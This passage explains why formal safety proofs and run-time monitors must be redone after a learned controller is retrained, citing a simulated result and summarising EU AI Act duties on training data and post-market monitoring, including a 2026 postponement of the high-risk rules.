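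Retraining can work very well. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated systems, retraining the controller and its certificate together reduced unsafe runs from 42.88% to 0.04%. The robot's corrected policy also did very well, but they ran it from the same starting positions as before, so the result doesn't show how the robot would cope with other faults.

An earlier proof does not apply to a retrained function. Correcting f at (1, 0) may leave a violation at (0.98, 0.3) or create one where the old function obeyed the rule. The developer therefore has to run the prover again and check that the monitored assumption is still sufficient. A monitor that estimates rates should restart its counts, because the old ones describe a different function.

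### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act regulates both the training data and the monitoring of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases and identify gaps. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Neither article requires a formal proof or a particular kind of run-time monitor.

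These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery.
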